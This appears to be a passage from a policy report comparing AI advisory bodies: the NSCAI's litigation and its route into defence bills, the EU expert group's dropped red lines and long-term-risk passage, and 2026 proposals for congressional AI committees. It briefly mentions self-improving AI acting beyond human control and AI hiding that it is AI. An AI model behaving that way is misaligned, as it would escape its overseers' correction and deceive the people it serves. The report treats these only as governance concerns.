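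California relied mainly on academics. The three leaders of its advisory group came from Stanford University, the University of California, Berkeley, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. One of them, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, had also co-founded an AI company, World Labs. Companies recruit so many of the leading AI researchers that a government will lose much expertise if it excludes everyone with a commercial interest.

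### Balance, openness and the NSCAI lawsuit

The United States has had rules for this problem since 1972. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the members of a committee that advises the executive branch should be "fairly balanced" in their points of view. The government must also protect the committee's advice from improper influence by special interests or by whoever appointed the members. Committees have to announce their meetings in advance, open them to the public and make their papers available, with exceptions for matters such as classified information.

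The rule on openness is much easier to enforce than the one on balance. A judge can see whether a meeting was closed to the public. To judge whether 15 people represent a fair range of opinion, a court has to decide which differences of opinion matter, and some courts have declined to rule on the question. The NSCAI, for example, was balanced by party but not between sellers of technology and the people whom the technology might harm.

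At first the NSCAI met in private and did not publish its papers. In September 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, sued for access under the Advisory Committee Act and the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request records from federal agencies. The government argued that the commission was not an agency. Judge Trevor McFadden ruled in December 2019 that it was, because Congress had described it in its founding law as an independent establishment of the federal government.

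The government then argued that an agency could not also be an advisory committee, and that the commission could therefore keep its meetings closed. McFadden also rejected this argument in June 2020, ruling that Congress could place both sets of duties on the same body and had done so. The commission held its first public meeting the following month.

The records the centre obtained included a May 2019 presentation comparing China's technology sector with America's, which shows that the commission was considering the race with China almost two years before its final report. The public could also follow the meeting where the commissioners approved that report. But the ruling came after more than a year of closed meetings and left the membership unchanged, so a lawsuit of this kind is a poor way to change who sits on a commission, even if it can show people what the commission is doing.

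Congress can avoid such lawsuits by writing an exemption. The U.S. Senate's *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that the Democrat Mark Warner and the Republican Mike Rounds introduced in March, would create a new AI commission and exempt it from both laws. It would also bar congressional leaders from appointing anyone with a personal or financial interest in the commission's work, a rule that would probably have kept several members off the NSCAI. But the exemption would make it harder for outsiders to check whether that rule works.

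### The proposals of autumn 2026

The commission in Warner and Rounds's bill would study the economic effects of AI. It would have to recommend laws on education, retraining, unemployment insurance, taxation and global competitiveness, and estimate changes in employment five and ten years ahead in each detailed industry category. The Office of Senator Warner's *Warner, Rounds Unveil Bipartisan Plan to Prepare American Workers* (2026) gives helping workers adapt and keeping the country competitive as the two main reasons for the commission. The list of duties mentions safety only in connection with self-driving vehicles, ships and aircraft, so commissioners would have little room to propose a plan for testing frontier AI.

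By the autumn, politicians were more worried about catastrophic risk. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, called in October for a commission that would produce an initial report within six months. Zoë Baird, a senior fellow at the Center for American Progress and a former Commerce Department adviser, wanted a mixture of congressional leaders, former officials, independent experts, public interest groups and companies, including AI developers. They would answer four questions:

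- What is the federal government's role, what capabilities does it need, and what can it do in an emergency?
- What are the responsibilities of those who develop and deploy AI, and how should the government enforce them?
- How should developers, government agencies and allied countries share information about risks?
- Which international alliances and agreements are most urgent?

Each question assumes that the government should do something about the risks. Baird argues that the debate about whether to act should be over once an industry warns that its own products could cause a catastrophe. The mandate would settle a disputed issue in advance, as the NSCAI's did by making the advancement of AI its goal. A commissioner who thought new rules unnecessary would have little opportunity to say so.

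The two mandates also differ on China. The NSCAI's mandate presented other countries' progress as something to measure and stay ahead of. In Baird's fourth question, China is a government the United States has to reach agreements with, because China has its own reasons to fear losing control of AI. But the NSCAI also favoured regular talks with China, and Baird also wants to preserve America's lead.

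Baird's precedents are less encouraging than they look. The 9/11 Commission followed an attack that killed almost 3,000 people, and even alarming warnings from executives may not put the same pressure on Congress. Her other example, Aspin-Brown, scored below the median in Tama's study. Baird is more persuasive about the Markle Foundation, a private organisation that she then led. It set up a task force on security and information in April 2002, before the 9/11 Commission existed, and agencies began to use the task force's proposals while the commission was still working. This is Baird's account of her own organisation, but it suggests that experts need not wait for Congress.

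The Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* recommends a committee to deal with the danger of automated AI research and development, in which AI systems improve AI. The committee's task would be almost the reverse of the NSCAI's, since it would begin by treating one way of advancing the technology as a threat. The task would also be much narrower, which ought to help if Tama's findings apply.

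A joint select committee consists of members of both chambers of Congress, so it is not an advisory commission. Its members could vote for their own proposals and would not have to persuade strangers to adopt them, but they would also bring their party loyalties. In 2011 Congress told a joint select committee of six Republicans and six Democrats to find ways to reduce the budget deficit and guaranteed fast votes on whatever it proposed, but the members failed to agree on anything.

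| Panel | Members | Main task | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSCAI | 15 executives, researchers and former officials | Advance AI for national security and defence | Created by law in 2018; closed in 2021 |
| Economy of the Future Commission | 4 legislators and 6 outside experts, with 4 non-voting officials | Recommend laws on the economic effects of AI | Bills in both chambers |
| Baird's commission on AI risk | Legislators, former officials, companies, public interest groups and independent experts | Define the government's role in managing AI risk | Proposal |
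| Joint select committee of the Center for American Progress | Legislators from both chambers | Address the danger of automated AI research | Proposal |

Several senators have made similar suggestions. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reported in September that Ben Ray Luján wanted a dedicated body to help Congress keep pace with the technology. In a letter summarised by the Office of Senator Gallego, Ruben Gallego also asked for a Senate select committee. It would cover subjects from national security and jobs to children, elections and energy, and would study how to establish safeguards while keeping the United States in the lead. This mandate is much broader than the one the Center for American Progress proposed.

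The midterm elections in November gave these ideas more weight. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) notes that Democrats will control both chambers, and the power to subpoena witnesses, from 3 January 2027. Senate Democrats began debating how to limit AI quickly, according to *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (Associated Press, 2026).

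John Hickenlooper suggested a select committee in a letter of 19 November to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, the rivals for Senate majority leader. He asks for outside evaluation of AI systems and clear rules to hold companies accountable. He also suggests considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable without people in control (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Hickenlooper thinks one advantage of the committee would be to make Democrats the party that Americans trust on AI. This may persuade fellow Democrats, but Republicans are unlikely to support a panel with that purpose.

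Van Hollen answered with a plan for a bipartisan joint committee that would hear from a range of experts and help write legislation, Giella (2026) reported four days later in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*. Van Hollen also wants to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, whose permanent staff of experts advised Congress until the office lost its funding in 1995. With such an office, legislators could get technical advice without appointing a new panel for each question.

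Neither Baird's proposed commission nor the joint select committee proposed by the Center for American Progress appears to have become a bill by early December 2026. The closest bill is Warner and Rounds's, which is still in committee. Its companion, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026* (2026), went to five committees in April and is also still in committee. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

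Baird had hoped for a commission's advice by the spring, but a six-month deadline would fall in June even if the commission were created in early December. The NSCAI's experience suggests that the work might take longer. Davis Wright Tremaine noted in 2018 that the law gave the NSCAI six months to report. The NSCAI published initial and interim reports in 2019 and its final report more than two and a half years after Trump signed the law.

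## How a report is drafted, and what agreement removes

A panel's members have to turn their mandate into a text, usually one that all of them will sign. The AI HLEG is a good example because it published a draft of its ethics guidelines less than four months before the final version of April 2019, and several people who took part later described the arguments. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group at the Commission, reports in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that the 52 members met in person nine times in nine months. Their rules told them to adopt documents by consensus and to vote only if they could not reach one. Any member could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion instead, but nobody did.

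### From red lines to critical concerns

Two members were responsible for defining the group's red lines: Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online fashion retailer Zalando. According to Klöver and Fanta, Metzinger and Bergmann organised several workshops and chose uses of AI that Europe should never allow. These included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens as practised in China, the automatic identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that conceal that they are AI.

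The European Commission was still using the term "red lines" that autumn. Its slides list a "Red Lines" session at a meeting in Helsinki in October 2018, and its *Agenda AI HLEG Meeting* (2018) lists a separate room for a subgroup of that name on 8 November. The AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), published on 18 December, covered the same four subjects under the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI", so the group had changed the heading before anyone outside it could comment.

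The draft also gave reasons for and against some uses of AI. It opposed identifying people without their consent, except to detect fraud, money laundering or terrorist financing. It warned against large-scale moral rating of people by governments, especially when it was disproportionate or had no legitimate purpose, and said people should be able to opt out of narrower scores. It said autonomous weapons could lead to an uncontrollable arms race but could also reduce collateral damage. The draft was firmest on hidden AI, and said people should always know, or be able to find out, whether they were dealing with a machine.

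In a note at the top of the section, the members acknowledged that they had not agreed on how concerning these uses were. But a list of fundamental rights a few pages earlier still contained one flat prohibition: citizens should "never be subject to systematic scoring by government".

In the final version, the concerns moved from the first chapter, on ethical purpose, to a last section that also lists the benefits of AI. As Smuha points out, the final text describes some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute. It also tells developers not to go ahead with a system in its current form if they can find no ethically acceptable trade-off. Metzinger therefore went too far when he told Klöver and Fanta that the document no longer contained any non-negotiable principles. But developers have to judge for themselves whether a trade-off is acceptable, whereas a list of forbidden uses would have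 settled the matter.

The evidence that industry removed the term comes mainly from people who wanted to keep it. Ursula Pachl of BEUC said that DigitalEurope's director, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, had made sure it was removed. Metzinger and Pachl had some reason to stress their opponents' power, but Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment rather than deny the story.

### The passage on long-term risks

The draft had a fifth concern, about AI far more capable than anything that existed in 2018. It gave three examples, with a long footnote on each:

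- **Artificial consciousness**, meaning AI systems with subjective experience. People might create large amounts of suffering in such systems, or have to grant them rights.
- **Artificial moral agents**, which would reach their own moral judgements and act on them. People might then find it harder to keep responsibility in human hands.
- **Self-improving artificial general intelligence (AGI)**, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks and can build more powerful successors without supervision. It might stop following human values even if its designers had carefully built them in.

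The AI HLEG draft described all three as speculative and probably very distant. It included them on the grounds that a small chance of very great harm can justify some spending now on research to reduce the uncertainty. According to a second note, the passage had been "highly controversial" among the members.

The group was still arguing about long-term risks in the last hour of its last meeting before it adopted the guidelines in March 2019. Most members accepted that somebody should assess such risks, but they disagreed about whether AGI and moral agents were among them. The public comments on the draft were just as divided. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics in the group, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if these concerns stayed in the guidelines.

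The final guidelines kept a short, general paragraph on longer-term concerns but removed the explanations of what might go wrong. The examples moved to a footnote, which records that some members took them seriously and many others thought them unrealistic. Klöver and Fanta write that the section disappeared completely apart from a footnote, but the general paragraph also remained.

This episode does not fit the claim that industry weakened the guidelines to protect its business. Smuha does not mention the threats to withdraw, but confirms that members often did not divide according to their employers on the most disputed points, including AGI. Consumer groups and companies had opposite interests over red lines, but the AGI dispute was about whether the danger was real, and academics disagreed among themselves about that as much as anyone. A group with fewer company members might well have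 cut the same passage.

The passage was also a significant loss. In November 2026, Senator Hickenlooper suggested that Congress consider banning self-improving AI, which the draft had placed in the very distant future less than eight years earlier.

| Subject | Draft, December 2018 | Final version, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical principles | Five, including a duty to do good | Four, without that duty |
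| Requirements for AI systems | Ten | Seven |
| Law and ethics | Combined in one condition | Two separate conditions |
| Conflicts between principles | No set way to resolve them | Do not proceed if there is no acceptable trade-off |
| Worrying uses | In the first chapter | In a last section, with the benefits of AI |
| Very capable AI | Three examples, each with a long footnote | A short paragraph, with the examples in one footnote |

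Some changes strengthened the text. Many commenters thought the draft confused ethics with law and might let companies substitute voluntary principles for legal duties. The group set up a small legal task force to correct this, and under the final version, AI must be lawful as well as ethical to count as trustworthy. The duty to do good was another of the most disputed points, and there too members of the same stakeholder group often took opposing sides.

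### The charge of ethics washing

Metzinger called the practice behind the guidelines "ethics washing", meaning that companies take part in ethical debates to delay or prevent laws. He thought politicians sometimes did the same. In a newspaper article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he described the guidelines as "a compromise of which I am not proud". He also rejected the idea of trustworthy AI. He argued that only people can be trustworthy, and that reliable AI will just help an untrustworthy company or government behave badly more effectively.

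Yet Metzinger had signed the guidelines, and the same article calls them the best in the world on their subject. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom had worked with him on passages that the group did not use. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Haggstrom (2019) shares Metzinger's disappointment and also quotes him as praising the guidelines' legal basis in European fundamental values. Metzinger complained that the parts on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies had lost their substance.

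Smuha replies that critics were blaming the group for its mandate, since the Commission had asked it for voluntary guidelines and wanted its advice on laws in a separate report. In that second report, published in June 2019, less than three months after the first, the members asked the EU to explore binding rules on the critical concerns and to consider compulsory checks before the use of AI systems that significantly affect people's lives. They spoke out against mass surveillance, lethal weapons and the scoring of citizens, according to Agence Europe's *Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence takes a position on sensitive issues*. The EU later prohibited some uses of AI by law. If companies had hoped that the ethics guidelines would prevent legislation, they were disappointed, though they may have gained some time from the pause in the group's work on laws.

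DIGITALEUROPE saw the drafting differently. Its *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), a statement by Bonefeld-Dahl on the day of publication, calls the result a breakthrough because such a diverse group had produced it, and says the members had worked hard to find consensus. Bonefeld-Dahl, who had helped lead the work on the guidelines' practical checklist, was most enthusiastic about the plan to let companies, public bodies and citizens try the checklist before the group completed it. The trial was also partly a way of coping with the deadline. Smuha says the members had wanted to test the checklist before releasing it but had run out of time. Bonefeld-Dahl's statement doesn't mention red lines or long-term risks.

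### Palladino's study of the group

Nicola Palladino, a political scientist at the University of Salerno, defends the group more systematically in *The role of the epistemic communities in the 'constitutionalization' of the Internet*. Palladino asked whether the AI HLEG was an epistemic community and whether it spread a commitment to fundamental rights. An epistemic community is a network of experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy goal.

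Palladino first used members' biographies to link those who had belonged to the same organisation. This connected 29 of the 52 in one large network, through bodies such as the engineers' association IEEE, the computer company IBM and European institutions. Another seven, all from private companies, formed a small separate network. The other 16 had no such links. Civil society organisations were more heavily represented among these 16 than among the connected members, so the people who most wanted strict rules may have started with the fewest allies.

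Palladino then collected articles, reports and public statements on AI by 40 of the members and coded the ideas in them by hand. The most common idea, expressed by 28 members, was that AI has both potential and risks. Twenty-five said that AI should be centred on people, and 24 said that designers should build values into it. Twenty-two mentioned human or fundamental rights, and 16 mentioned safety. Palladino found a real difference of opinion only on regulation. Members from business warned against heavy rules, while those from civil society wanted specific laws.

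Palladino concluded that the group was an epistemic community strongly committed to fundamental rights, and that it influenced policy. More than 12 national and international policy documents from 2019 and 2020 referred to the guidelines, as did several Commission papers. Companies including IBM, SAP and the insurer AXA endorsed or cited them.

The figures show that many members used the same language, but they are weaker evidence of commitment. Twenty-two of 40 is just over half, and a company's public statement on AI is likely to mention rights whatever it lobbies for in private. Palladino had to use some statements made after the group began work and some issued by a member's organisation rather than the member. He also had no transcripts of the meetings, so he could not trace what the members removed from the text or why. A reference to the guidelines in a later strategy does not prove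 that the strategy would have been different without them.

His results are also compatible with Metzinger's complaint, because members can all support fundamental rights and still refuse to say which uses of AI violate them. Regulation was the one subject that divided them, and it is the subject that a list of forbidden uses raises most directly.

### The NSCAI's separate paper on ethics

The NSCAI handled ethics by giving it to a small subgroup, which wrote a paper of its own. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft chaired the subgroup, and the other members were Jason Matheny, Mignon Clyburn and José-Marie Griffiths. Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*, recommend practices for US national security agencies in five areas:

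- keeping AI systems in line with democratic values and the law
- engineering
- the performance of systems
- the way people and AI work together
- accountability and governance

For each area, the paper explains the issue, describes a current problem, lists practices to adopt and identifies where more research is needed. One example is a Pentagon project to predict which service members may soon become unfit for duty. The paper compares it with a commercial system that selected patients for extra care and had put Black patients at a disadvantage. It describes its recommendations as "a floor, rather than a ceiling".

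The commission published a first version of the paper in July 2020, about eight months before its final report, and put an updated one in an appendix to that report. Much of the thinking in chapter 7, on when people can justifiably rely on AI systems, and chapter 8, on privacy, civil liberties and civil rights, also came from the paper. All 15 commissioners approved the report, although two had abstained from other chapters.

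The subgroup had an easier job than Metzinger and Bergmann. It advised agencies on how to build and use AI well, without asking them to give up any particular use. It based its standards largely on commitments the United States had already made, such as the Constitution, human rights treaties and the laws of war. On weapons, Horvitz and colleagues cite an existing Pentagon directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commissioner whose company sold computing to the military could accept this advice without losing business.

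The separate paper probably helped as well. Four commissioners could work out the details and publish them early, and the other 11 could then draw on the paper without rewriting every line. Metzinger and Bergmann's proposals, by contrast, had to go into a single document that all 52 members would sign. But the two panels differed too much in size and purpose for the comparison to show that a separate paper would have kept the red lines in.

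### The price of unanimity

Panels have good reason to seek agreement, since governments adopted more of the main recommendations from the unanimous commissions in Tama's study than from the others. But when a panel needs everyone's signature, each member has something close to a veto. Supporters of a passage have to persuade the whole group to add it, while one determined opponent may be enough to remove it. The AI HLEG could in theory have held a vote, but it would then have lost the appearance of unity.

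Some members have a stronger veto than others. Ethics guidelines from a group with only four ethics experts would have had little authority if two well-known academics in the field had resigned over them. Metzinger could have made a similar threat, or written a dissent naming the uses he wanted to forbid. Instead he signed the guidelines and criticised them in the press, so the group kept its consensus and officials had no formal record of what he had proposed.

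Members can limit what is lost through agreement by recording their disagreements in the report. The AI HLEG did this in its December 2018 draft, which stated which passages the members could not agree on. The final version had a single footnote about the argument over AGI and gave no sign that the group had once had a subgroup on red lines.

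## How the NSCAI turned recommendations into US law

The NSCAI began sending Congress specific proposals in March 2020, a year before its final report, and some were already law when the report came out. Tama's findings gave little reason to expect this from a commission with a broad mandate that Congress had created without a crisis to prompt it. The commissioners did it by timing their proposals to fit Congress's schedule and drafting legislation themselves.

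### Recommendations timed to the budget

The NSCAI's interim report of November 2019 contained 27 preliminary judgments, and its final report was not due until March 2021. *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) explained that the commission would not wait for the final report, because AI was developing quickly and Congress would decide during 2020 what to authorise and spend in the next fiscal year. From then on, the commission would publish recommendations every quarter, as soon as it was confident of them.

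The NSCAI's first set of recommendations came out shortly after the president's annual budget request, while Congress was considering its defence and spending bills. It had seven parts that could each be read alone, covering research money, the Pentagon's use of AI, the workforce, chips and 5G networks, allies, ethics, and foreign threats (the last was classified). One appendix listed funding amounts and another supplied legislative language.

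The commissioners wanted Congress to double non-defence AI research funding immediately, to $2 billion. They argued that federal funding for computer science had grown by 12.7 per cent in five years while tenure-track university posts in the field had grown by 118 per cent, so agencies were rejecting more and more research proposals. Doubling the funding required new money. The commissioners generally suggested paying for their defence recommendations by moving funds within the existing total, which made those recommendations easier to accept.

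The second set followed in July 2020. The commissioners approved its 35 recommendations unanimously, according to Defense Daily's *National Security Commission Approves Latest AI Recommendations*. In the accompanying memo (NSCAI, 2020), they admitted that they were writing ethical guidelines while many of the implications were still hypothetical. They discussed their work at a House Armed Services subcommittee hearing on 17 September (House Armed Services Committee, *Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Effort*, 2021). A third set came in October, and NSCAI staff again attached legislative language and a funding chart.

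The NSCAI's final report came with proposed bills for Congress and executive orders for the president, as Schmidt, Work and colleagues told two House subcommittees in March 2021 (*Joint Written Testimony*, 2021). This saved legislators a lot of work, because a member of Congress who likes an idea still needs somebody to define the terms, find the law to amend and decide which official will be responsible. *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security* (2021), a Wired article, describes the drafts as letting lawmakers copy and paste the group's ideas into law.

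The commission also stayed open for six months after its final report, unlike the many panels that disband once they publish. Its executive director, Yll Bajraktari, said the commissioners would use the time to get specific proposals into the next defence bill, according to Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*.

### Why the defence bill

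Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year for more than six decades. The House and Senate armed services committees each write a version, and negotiators combine the two. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes it as one of the few bills that Congress must pass every year. A proposal that would never get a vote of its own can become law as one section among hundreds, because opponents would have to reject the whole defence bill to stop it.

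President Trump vetoed the 2021 National Defense Authorization Act in December 2020 for reasons unrelated to AI. Congress overrode the veto on 1 January 2021, and the commission's proposals became law with the rest of the bill.

The bill also has limits. It authorises programmes but usually leaves the money to separate appropriations bills, and the armed services committees have little say over subjects such as immigration, which belong to other committees. In the House Armed Services Committee's *Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Representative Jim Langevin, who chaired one of the House subcommittees, counted over 100 recommendations to Congress in the commission's final report, of which over 50 concerned the Armed Services Committee. The commission needed other committees, and often other bills, to enact the rest.

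### From a memo to section 232

One of the March 2020 proposals concerned the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Pentagon had set up in 2018 to spread the use of AI through the armed forces. Its director reported to the Pentagon's chief information officer. The commissioners thought the center needed support from the Pentagon's top leaders to overcome resistance in the bureaucracy. They recommended that the director report directly to the defense secretary, and that a three-star general or admiral with significant operational experience continue to lead the center.

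Langevin and Elise Stefanik, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, promoted a package of provisions based on the March recommendations, together with the chairman of the full committee, Adam Smith, and its senior Republican, Mac Thornberry. The House and Senate passed their versions of the defence bill in July, and negotiators published the final text on 3 December. Under section 232, the director reports to the deputy secretary of defense, one level lower than the commissioners had asked for.

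The final text came nine months after the memo. Robert Work, the commission's vice chairman and a former deputy secretary, told the House Armed Services Committee in March 2021 that the new arrangement was "a strong first step". By Tama's standard, this was partial adoption. The arrangement ended in 2022, when the Pentagon merged the centre into a new office for data and AI.

### Nineteen recommendations or 190 laws

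The commission counted 19 of its recommendations in the 2021 NDAA. Langevin counted 13 provisions, most of them about the workforce. The two figures are compatible because Langevin included only provisions based on the March 2020 recommendations, and the commission had made many more by the time the bill passed. Recommendations and provisions also don't always match one to one.

Many of the 19 recommendations were modest. One was for the Pentagon to use an existing exchange programme to bring in more AI specialists from technology companies. Others covered training for human resources staff and tests of recruits' aptitude for computational thinking. The commission did not publish what share of its proposals by then the 19 represented, but it would be small, since the July set alone contained 35.

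*U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, gives a much larger number. It reports that the recommendations were "enshrined in over 190 laws this year alone" and credits Wired. But Wired's *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security* reports 19 recommendations in a single law and does not mention 190. Congress passed fewer than 100 laws on all subjects in 2021. The Batch also gives the figure of 19, citing the commission's former spokesperson Tara Rigler.

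The figure of "over 190" recommendations most likely comes from a stray zero. *National Security Commission on AI to Disband in October; Robert Work Quoted* (Leishman, 2024) gives the commission's closing count as "over 19", and there is no sign that the larger figure is a real count.

Congress also required the Pentagon to respond to the recommendations that Congress had not enacted. Section 247 of the 2022 NDAA, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247*, required the defense secretary to report every year for two years on each recommendation concerning the department. The secretary had to state whether the Pentagon would carry it out and, if so, by when and with what resources. The secretary also had to justify rejecting a recommendation or claiming that a separate effort already did the same thing. The section also required a briefing at least once a year on progress and funding.

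Section 247 addressed a common weakness of temporary panels, because the Pentagon still had to answer questions about the commission's recommendations after the commission closed in October 2021. But the Pentagon could comply by explaining why it would do nothing, and the section did not cover recommendations to other departments. In expert reactions to the 2022 NDAA published in December 2021 by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, one commentator called the law a solid first step but wanted it to include more of the commission's proposals on recruiting talent and on research infrastructure (CNAS, 2021).

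### The fate of 13 recommendations

The table follows 13 of the commission's recommendations to 2026 and labels each by its main purpose, either "safety" or "race" (helping the United States stay ahead). Some served both purposes. For example, Schmidt and colleagues wanted testing partly so that military operators would be willing to use AI.

| Recommendation | Purpose | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| Joint AI Center director to report to the defense secretary | Race | Adopted in part in the 2021 NDAA |
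| Steering committee on emerging technology, led by the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies | Race | Adopted in part: optional in the 2021 NDAA; a similar committee required in the 2026 NDAA |
| Non-defence AI research funding of $32 billion a year by 2026 | Race | Not adopted |
| Domestic chip manufacturing | Race | Adopted: authorised in the 2021 NDAA and funded in 2022 |
| National research computing resource | Race | Adopted in part: task force in 2021, pilot in 2024 |
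| Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House | Race | Not adopted |
| Digital service academy | Race | Not adopted |
| More visas and green cards for skilled immigrants | Race | Not adopted |
| Chip equipment export controls, coordinated with allies | Race | Adopted by the executive branch in 2022 and by allies in 2023 |
| Better testing and evaluation of military AI | Safety | Adopted in part: the 2026 NDAA requires a framework by June 2027 |
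| Stronger civil liberties oversight | Safety | Adopted in part in the 2023 NDAA |
| Human control of nuclear launch, with similar commitments from Russia and China | Safety | Adopted in part: joint statement with China in 2024 |
| Talks with rivals on military AI | Safety | Adopted in part: US and Chinese officials met in 2024 to discuss AI risks |

The largest success was in chips. The commissioners wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China and to have several domestic sources of the most advanced chips. The 2021 NDAA authorised subsidies for factories, and the CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026).

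Carrying out the laws has been slower than passing them. When the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, checked on 40 projects, companies had completed 24 of 161 milestones, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. In 2026, GAO was still asking the Commerce Department for plans and timelines to meet requirements of the 2021 law, including those for a national semiconductor centre.

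The commission had less success with research funding. Its final report called for non-defence AI research funding to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. That schedule implies $2 billion in 2022, the sum the commissioners had originally wanted for 2021, so the plan was already a year behind their original goal when they published it. In *Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari*, prepared for a Senate forum in 2023, Bajraktari was still asking for the $32 billion. He also repeated his requests for the research computing resource, the Technology Competitiveness Council and more H-1B visas, which let employers hire skilled foreign workers. In September 2025, Trump instead made these visas harder to get by imposing a $100,000 fee on many new applications.

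All four safety recommendations had some effect, but the commission also asked for less in them. On nuclear weapons, it wanted the government to affirm its existing policy that only people can authorise their use, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made such a statement in November 2024, but Russia did not join it. On civil liberties, Congress told the White House budget office in the 2023 NDAA to consider the commission's paper on responsible AI when writing guidance for federal agencies. The law's citation of the paper is unusually direct evidence of influence, though the office could consider the paper without following its advice.

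In Wired's *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security*, Ben Winters, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, supported some of the safety proposals but said the commission leaned heavily towards deploying AI rather than constraining it. He pointed to the lack of a comprehensive privacy law or concrete rights for people whom AI harms. In their testimony, the commissioners mentioned national data protection legislation as a defence against foreign governments that collect data on Americans, but they were less interested in what American companies do with the same data.

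### AI in the 2026 defence bill

Since late 2022, Congress has passed most of its AI legislation in the annual defence bill (NDAA), according to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026). The 2026 NDAA, which became law in December 2025, has nearly two dozen AI provisions in its 1,259 pages. Many promote military use of AI, for example through pilot programmes that use it to maintain vehicles and a task force on "sandboxes", isolated computing environments where staff can experiment with AI.

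Other provisions reduce links with China. They ban AI made by the Chinese company DeepSeek from Pentagon systems and restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and high-performance computing. The law authorises $150 million a year for two years to enforce the investment rules. Kraus notes that the Trump administration has meanwhile been working to approve sales of powerful AI chips to China.

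The law also contains safety measures. The Pentagon must notify Congress within 30 days if it waives its rules on autonomous weapons, and the intelligence agencies must set testing standards for common uses of AI. Section 1533 sets up a team to write a common framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models, covering performance, testing, security and ethical principles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

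The framework could fill a gap. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* says the Pentagon lacks standardised, comprehensive safety benchmarks for AI. But the team has until June 2027 to finish the framework and until January 2028 to assess the major systems. Basumallik and colleagues point out that a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and that systems still in research or testing do not count. The most powerful models may have few users, so they could fall outside the requirement.

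Section 1535 requires a steering committee similar to the one the NSCAI proposed in 2020. Its chairs are the deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, two of the three officials the NSCAI had named. The third, from the intelligence agencies, is not included. The committee also has a narrower subject. It must prepare the Pentagon for advanced AI, including AGI, and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The law gives it no staff or budget of its own. By the end of June 2026, three months after the deadline for setting up the committee, the Pentagon had published nothing to show that it existed.

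The Pentagon may also not carry out the safety provisions as Congress intended. In a January 2026 strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The NSCAI had wanted both speed and testing, but its recommendations on speed suit the Pentagon's current leaders better.

The defence bill still attracts proposals that might not pass alone. Senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI companies to the 2027 bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Basumallik and colleagues note that the 2027 bill could also include another attempt to override state AI laws, after an earlier attempt was dropped from the previous bill shortly before that bill passed.

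But the bill has become more partisan. The House passed its 2027 version in July by only 216 votes to 212, mostly on party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared that version with one that had passed only the Senate Armed Services Committee. The final bill usually attracts more support than the first House version, but a future commission may not be received as well as the NSCAI was.

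### Proposals that already had backers

Several of the commission's successful recommendations already had supporters. In February 2020, a month before the commission issued its first set of recommendations, the White House proposed doubling non-defence AI research by 2022. The commissioners acknowledged this proposal and asked Congress to reach the target sooner. The Pentagon also approved ethical principles for AI that February, so officials already accepted the basis of the commission's advice on responsible use.

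Export controls had backing inside the executive branch too. Before the commission made its first recommendations, the Trump administration was already pressing the Netherlands not to sell China the most advanced chipmaking machines. The Biden administration imposed much wider controls in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands adopted their own in 2023. The commission's final report may have helped make the case for export controls, but the policy predated it.

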